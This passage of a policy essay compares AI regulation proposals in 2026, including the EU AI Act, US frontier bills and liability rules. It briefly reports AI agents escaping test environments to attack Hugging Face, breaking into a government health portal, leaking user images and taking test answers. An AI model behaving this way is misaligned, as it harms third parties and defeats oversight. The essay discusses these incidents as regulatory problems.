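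Her description was fair in September, when the accord had no timetable. The deadlines make it a little more than theatre, because outsiders will at least be able to ask in January whether each company has an auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

The fear of regulatory capture can lead to opposite conclusions. Vice President Vance distrusted the companies' requests for regulation. At the launch of the accord, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Gebru suspects the same companies of manipulating the government and wants it to enforce the law against them. If the danger is that companies will write the rules,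 a voluntary accord is a strange remedy, because it leaves even more of the details to them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Legislation is a better test of a company's intentions than an essay, because its wording determines who can do what. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before legislators.

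Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

Each provision would have helped a leading developer. Without licensing, nobody outside the company has to confirm that an evaluator is competent or independent, which matters a great deal if Gebru and Gyges are right about METR. The court test is hard to meet because the company would hold most of the relevant evidence. A judge could order the company to produce it, but the government would first need enough information to bring a case. It is also hard to show that a danger is "imminent" when it may develop gradually, and the standard would be useless against most of the harms that concern the critics.

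The bill, however, fits Gebru's account, in which companies want to head off stronger regulation, better than the textbook story of capture. In the textbook story, a leading company asks for heavy rules that its rivals cannot afford, but safety advocates complained that this bill's rules were too light. Weak federal rules can benefit a company more than no federal rules if they replace stricter state ones.

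Anthropic responded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. In his November essay, Amodei mostly left states free to go further than the federal rules he proposed. Karpf had predicted that Amodei would revise his proposals if they got in Anthropic's way, but on state laws, at least, the change after the leak went the other way. People who trust Anthropic can call the original wording a drafting error, while others can say the company backed down because it was caught. Either way, the leak helped, because without it Congress and the public could not have argued about the bill.

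### Sincerity and incentive

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) also doubted that self-restraint would survive the profit motive. The editorial mentioned that Altman had suggested postponing OpenAI's share sale because of safety concerns, a step Karpf faulted Amodei for not taking. Gebru dismissed the talk of delay, telling 澎湃新闻 that the companies had never been ready to go public and were using safety as an excuse.

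If going ahead with a share sale and postponing one both count as evidence that a company is insincere, we can't use the share sale to judge its sincerity. Judging executives by their motives often runs into this problem. Admirers can attribute almost anything Anthropic does to conscience, while critics can attribute the same action to marketing.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people can support the same rule out of conscience or self-interest. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it removed their legal competitors for a day. In AI, the same person can have both motives. Amodei may sincerely believe that unchecked AI is dangerous and also benefit if the law requires the kind of testing Anthropic already does. His motives don't determine whether the danger is real or whether the rule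 is a good one.

A better test of a proposed rule is whether it would still work if the person proposing it were lying. Embedded evaluators would be useful even inside a company that wanted to deceive them if the law gave them access, let them report everything to a regulator in confidence, and stopped companies from dismissing them. Under Anthropic's current arrangement, METR can reveal that evidence is missing but cannot show the public what that evidence is, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it wants.

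Voluntary schemes therefore depend most on the quality outsiders are least able to judge. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access before any law required it, and METR's criticisms have been useful. But Amodei will not run Anthropic forever, and the same rules would have to work at OpenAI and SpaceX, whose leaders Karpf trusts much less.

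## Regulation to protect rights and affected people

In 2023, Gebru and colleagues asked for regulation that "protects the rights and interests of people", but they did not specify who would owe a duty or who could enforce it. A law needs to specify both if it is to restrain even a dishonest company. Lawyers would call this approach rights-based regulation because it is based on the rights of affected people and the liability of companies, whereas a limit on frontier training is based on what a model can do.

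### Turning the demands into rules

A disclosure rule would apply to any company that trains a model and offers it to others. The company would have to publish where its training data came from and how it built the model, but could give the most sensitive details to a regulator in confidence. Who could use the published information would depend on how detailed it was. A newspaper could learn from a list of the main websites that the company had copied its articles, but an illustrator whose drawings appear on hundreds of other people's sites would need a searchable index.

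A rule for labelling synthetic media would need to make developers put a machine-readable mark in everything their models produce, and make anyone who publishes a realistic fake disclose that it is fake. A fraudster could still use an open-weight model and switch the marking off, so the rule would do more to help people recognise ordinary synthetic media than to stop deliberate deception.

The critics also want developers to be held accountable for what their products do. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company was careless, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. Under strict liability, the person has to show only that the product caused the harm and, in some versions, that it was defective. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for something similar in a model bill on product liability for US states. It says developers are best placed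 to prevent harm because they have "functionally exclusive access" to the training data, design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe.

To protect data workers, the law would have to cover the companies that hire outsourcing firms as well as the firms themselves. If OpenAI and its contractor Sama had been jointly responsible for the labellers in Kenya, a labeller could have claimed unpaid wages or damages for psychological injury from either. Kenya's Court of Appeal moved towards this in September 2024, when it allowed former Facebook moderators to sue Meta in Kenya although a contractor had employed them. The law could also set minimum pay, a daily limit on disturbing material and a right to independent counselling.

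For creators, consent could mean that a company has to ask before using their work, or only that it has to stop if they object. Payment could go through a collecting society, as it does for songs on the radio. Suppose a developer paid $1 billion a year for a training set of 10 trillion words. At a hundredth of a cent per word, the author of a 100,000-word novel would receive $10 a year. Many authors might therefore value the right to refuse more than the right to payment.

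The demand that affected people have a say is the vaguest, since it could mean anything from a chance to comment to a veto. It would bind the companies and public bodies that adopt AI systems.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to the critics' programme. It bans a few uses, such as most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and attaches conditions to others that it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025), as well as helping officials examine asylum and visa claims. Among other duties, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting creators who opt out.

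In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that it came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Businesses had complained that the technical standards were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the new starting dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of one year. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and made it easier to process personal data to detect bias.

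It also added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The chatbot Grok had produced both kinds of material on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that this had led to investigations abroad and a unanimous US Senate vote for a bill on AI-enabled sexual exploitation. The public scandal led to new bans within a year, but people whom software had rejected for a job or a loan had to wait until the end of 2027 for protection.

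| Part of the AI Act | Whom it mainly binds | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited uses | Sellers and users | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Intimate images without consent; child abuse material | Sellers and users | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk duties | Developers, and organisations that use the systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
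| Labelling of synthetic media | Developers, and people who publish deepfakes | 2 August 2026, slightly later for some existing systems | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose model duties | Model developers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | €15 million or 3% |

Two other EU directives fill some of the gaps, though neither would help a data labeller in Nairobi get better pay. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Its maker will be liable, without proof of carelessness, if a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The other directive, due by 2 December 2026, gives delivery riders and other platform workers in the EU a right to human review of important automated decisions.

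### Three American bills

The United States has no equivalent federal law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers. The penalties are low, with caps of between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. At its latest revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour.

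*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Under the July version, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out, large developers would publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Breaking these rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day.
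- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain capability. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

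The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws, which matters to the critics as well as to safety advocates. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have cancelled a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The critics would have lost this disclosure in exchange for audits of catastrophic risk.

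Trahan has put one of the critics' main demands in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

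### Enforcing the laws that already exist

Some of what the critics want may not need new legislation. Karpf cited Lina Khan's call for tougher enforcement. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until January 2025, often said there was "no AI exemption" from existing law.

Two cases from her time there show what it can do. In 2022 the FTC made the company formerly called Weight Watchers delete algorithms it had built from children's data. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, because the software had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. An order to delete a model would severely punish a company that had spent billions training it.

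This approach is vulnerable to changes in the agency's leadership. In December 2025, after Khan had left, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, and cited President Trump's AI policy as a reason. The agency also has no authority over how most government bodies use AI.

Copyright law has brought some creators money but hasn't settled whether AI developers need their consent. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, but not build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book covered. The settlement compensated authors for piracy, and under the ruling a developer that buys one copy of each book might owe them nothing more.

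| Demand | European Union | United States | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data and design | Public data summary; design details for regulators | Data summary in California; FRONTIER would add reports on capabilities and risks | Partly met |
| Labelling of synthetic media | Required | Required of large services in California; no general federal rule | Met in the EU, partly met in the US |
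| Liability of builders | Strict for defects that cause physical damage, injury or data loss | Existing injury and consumer law; CLAIM and SAFE would extend it | Partly met |
| Protection of data workers | Little for workers abroad | Ordinary labour law; not a stated aim of the three frontier bills | Mostly absent |
| Consent and pay for creators | Right to opt out, but no general right to payment for training | Courts decide case by case | Consent partly met, pay mostly absent |
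| A formal say for affected people | Advisory bodies and a right to complain | A right to comment on proposed regulations | Consultation only |

### An asylum claim refused by mistake

Suppose a woman applies for asylum in an EU country. Software analyses a recording of her voice and wrongly classifies her as coming from outside the region she named, and an official refuses her claim. Germany's asylum office has used dialect-recognition software since 2017 as one source of evidence about where applicants come from.

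Such a tool can sound accurate and still do a lot of harm. Suppose it is right 85% of the time, and 900 of every 1,000 applicants are truthful about their origin. It will wrongly flag 135 truthful people and correctly flag 85 of the 100 who are not, so more than 60% of the people it flags will have told the truth.

Under asylum law, this woman can demand written reasons and appeal to a court. Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. She could argue that the official relied heavily on the software too. From December 2027, the AI Act should also require the developer to test the tool for accuracy and the agency to tell her that it used it. The Act also includes a right to an explanation, but it is uncertain whether she could rely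 on it before the high-risk rules start.

These protections are weaker for migrants than for most people. The EU's public register of high-risk systems omits those used for migration, which are listed in entries only officials can see. Governments can exempt their own agencies from fines, and tools that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply. The AI Now Institute found that people often can't see the automated systems used to judge them. Someone who doesn't know that software misjudged her voice is unlikely to challenge the result. Brookings proposed clear rules about where AI may replace human decision-makers, which would help even people who never learn about the software.

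Legal action can also stop a bad tool from being used on anyone. In 2020 two campaign groups challenged software that the British Home Office used to sort visa applications partly by nationality. The Home Office stopped using the software before the case reached a hearing.

A limit on frontier training would do almost nothing for the woman. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the dialect software took 10¹⁹, it would fall below that threshold by a factor of ten million. Her refusal would not count as a catastrophe either, which the bill defines as a single incident that involves weapons, serious crimes by AI or loss of control, and causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. A halt might stop the agency from replacing its officials with a more powerful general model, but it would leave the faulty tool in use.

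### A dangerous model that nobody has released

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into most computer networks, and is testing it internally. The model has no customers and has harmed nobody.

Most of the critics' rules barely apply here, because the company has published no synthetic media that needs a label and made no decision that anyone could appeal. Authors might sue over the training data, and data labellers over their pay, but both could win without making the model any safer. The prospect of liability might encourage the company to be careful, but it would not require the company to let anyone check.

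Limits on frontier models are designed for this case. A cap on training might have stopped the company from building the model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the company used it, even internally. The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend development or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and fine the company up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

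The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing a model, which might be too late because a model can do harm during testing. The US government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, then approved a broad launch on 8 July 2026, as the Center for American Progress recounts. These controls on release did not stop a GPT-5.6 model and a stronger unreleased one from attacking Hugging Face from inside a test that month.

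But people still need rights when a safety limit fails. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists other incidents that OpenAI admitted after the attack, in which agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government health portal. Those users need to know what happened and may deserve compensation, and a cap on training provides neither.

### The European inquiries into escaped agents

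The escapes also raise the question of whether the AI Act applies inside laboratories. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

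Some lawyers argue that a research exemption protects the companies. The Act generally excludes testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This makes sense for a prototype that stays in the laboratory, but it is much harder to defend once an agent has entered a stranger's computers, because the stranger never agreed to take part in the research.

The duty to report incidents is also uncertain. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. The Act defines it by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a computer system and takes test answers might cause none of these. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving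 RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and had not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

Even a finding against the companies might not cost them much. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, and both companies are growing fast. If Anthropic's 2025 revenue was four times its third-quarter revenue of $1.4 billion, a fine decided in 2026 could not exceed about $170 million, which is less than it now earns in a day. A fine decided in 2027 could be far larger. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in Europe is probably the greater threat.

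### Harm that no court can repair

Safety advocates object that liability comes too late. A court can make a company pay for a broken network, but the court, the company and the people owed compensation may not survive a large enough catastrophe.

Liability also deters too little when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the company has only $500 billion to lose, its expected loss is $50 million, so the threat of lawsuits justifies only a twentieth of the precautions society would want. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

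The critics can answer that liability works before anything goes wrong, because companies and their insurers try to avoid being sued. The Future of Life Institute (2026) agrees, arguing that strict liability gives developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". Its proposal would allow class actions and forbid companies to force victims into private arbitration. Yet the full bill, the institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), acknowledges that some harm would be larger than any victim or business customer could "absorb or insure". As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Under his approach, OpenAI could have owed Hugging Face far more than the cost of its repairs.

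A better answer is that the critics wanted companies to have the burden of creating safe tools as well as liability, and a regulator can require proof of safety before release. The asylum case also needs prevention, because if officials deport the woman to a country where someone kills her, damages cannot repair that either. Her most important right is therefore to stay until a court has heard her appeal. Liability is still a weak answer to extinction, since Weil's method works only if small accidents come first and courts recognise them as warnings.

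### Who speaks for the people affected

New York City tried to give outsiders a say in 2018, when it set up a task force on the automated systems its agencies used. The mayor's office chose the members, who included academics, campaigners and officials. The city never gave them a full list of the systems they were supposed to discuss. After 18 months the task force published general recommendations, and AI Now published its own critical report.

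In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation, running from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism unless people had some assurance that it would affect the decision. In 2023, Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people on limited matters, such as interface design, and rarely let them decide whether to build the system.

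Mona Sloane and colleagues call the misuse of participatory exercises "participation-washing". They point out that people who label data already take part in building AI, usually with little pay or control. Inviting a few of them to a workshop would not raise their pay or give them more control.

How representatives are chosen matters as much as the power they have. If a company picks the representatives, it can avoid its harshest critics. A lottery is fairer but can miss small groups. If one resident in 200 is an asylum seeker, an assembly of 100 randomly chosen residents has a 61% chance of including none. Refugee organisations could nominate people instead, though they would not represent every refugee.

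German employees elect works councils, and an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A similar rule for asylum software might let a panel nominated by refugee and legal aid groups suspend a tool until independent experts had tested it. The agency using the tool would object that this gives outsiders control over public decisions. A time limit on the suspension and a right of appeal to a court would partly answer that objection, while still letting the panel do more than comment.

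The people affected by an unreleased frontier model are harder to identify, because an escaped agent could harm almost anyone. A national legislature may be the best available body to represent them, even though it poorly represents migrants who can't vote.

### Rules that could serve both camps

Safety and consumer groups have already asked for some of the same laws. In a September letter to US Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause joined the Future of Life Institute in calling for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. However, the groups justified these measures by citing catastrophic risk and did not mention data workers or creators, so the letter is better evidence of agreement about methods than about whom the law should protect.

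Incident reporting may be the easiest place to start. Under the July FRONTIER Act, companies would report thefts of model weights, loss of control and some kinds of deception by a model. The EU's definition of a serious incident already includes breaches of fundamental rights. A single law could require reports both when an AI agent breaks into a computer and when an agency finds that its software has wrongly flagged 135 truthful people. The law would have to cover near misses and testing, and require the agency to tell the people wrongly flagged as well as the regulator.

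Disclosing training data could also serve two purposes: telling artists whether a company used their work, and telling safety researchers whether it used detailed instructions for making a pathogen. Artists would need a public, searchable index, but researchers would have to receive any precise list of dangerous documents confidentially, because publishing it would be unwise.

In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". Checking pay records or image licences is much more familiar work. A joint audit law could therefore start with labour, data and security records while researchers develop better tests for loss of control. The law would still need independent auditors whom companies could not choose or dismiss.

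Whistleblower protection would make all of these rules easier to enforce. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried Kokotajlo and his colleagues were not yet illegal. A law that protected reports of serious danger and covered contractors abroad as well as employees would help engineers report an escaped model and labellers report a colleague's breakdown.
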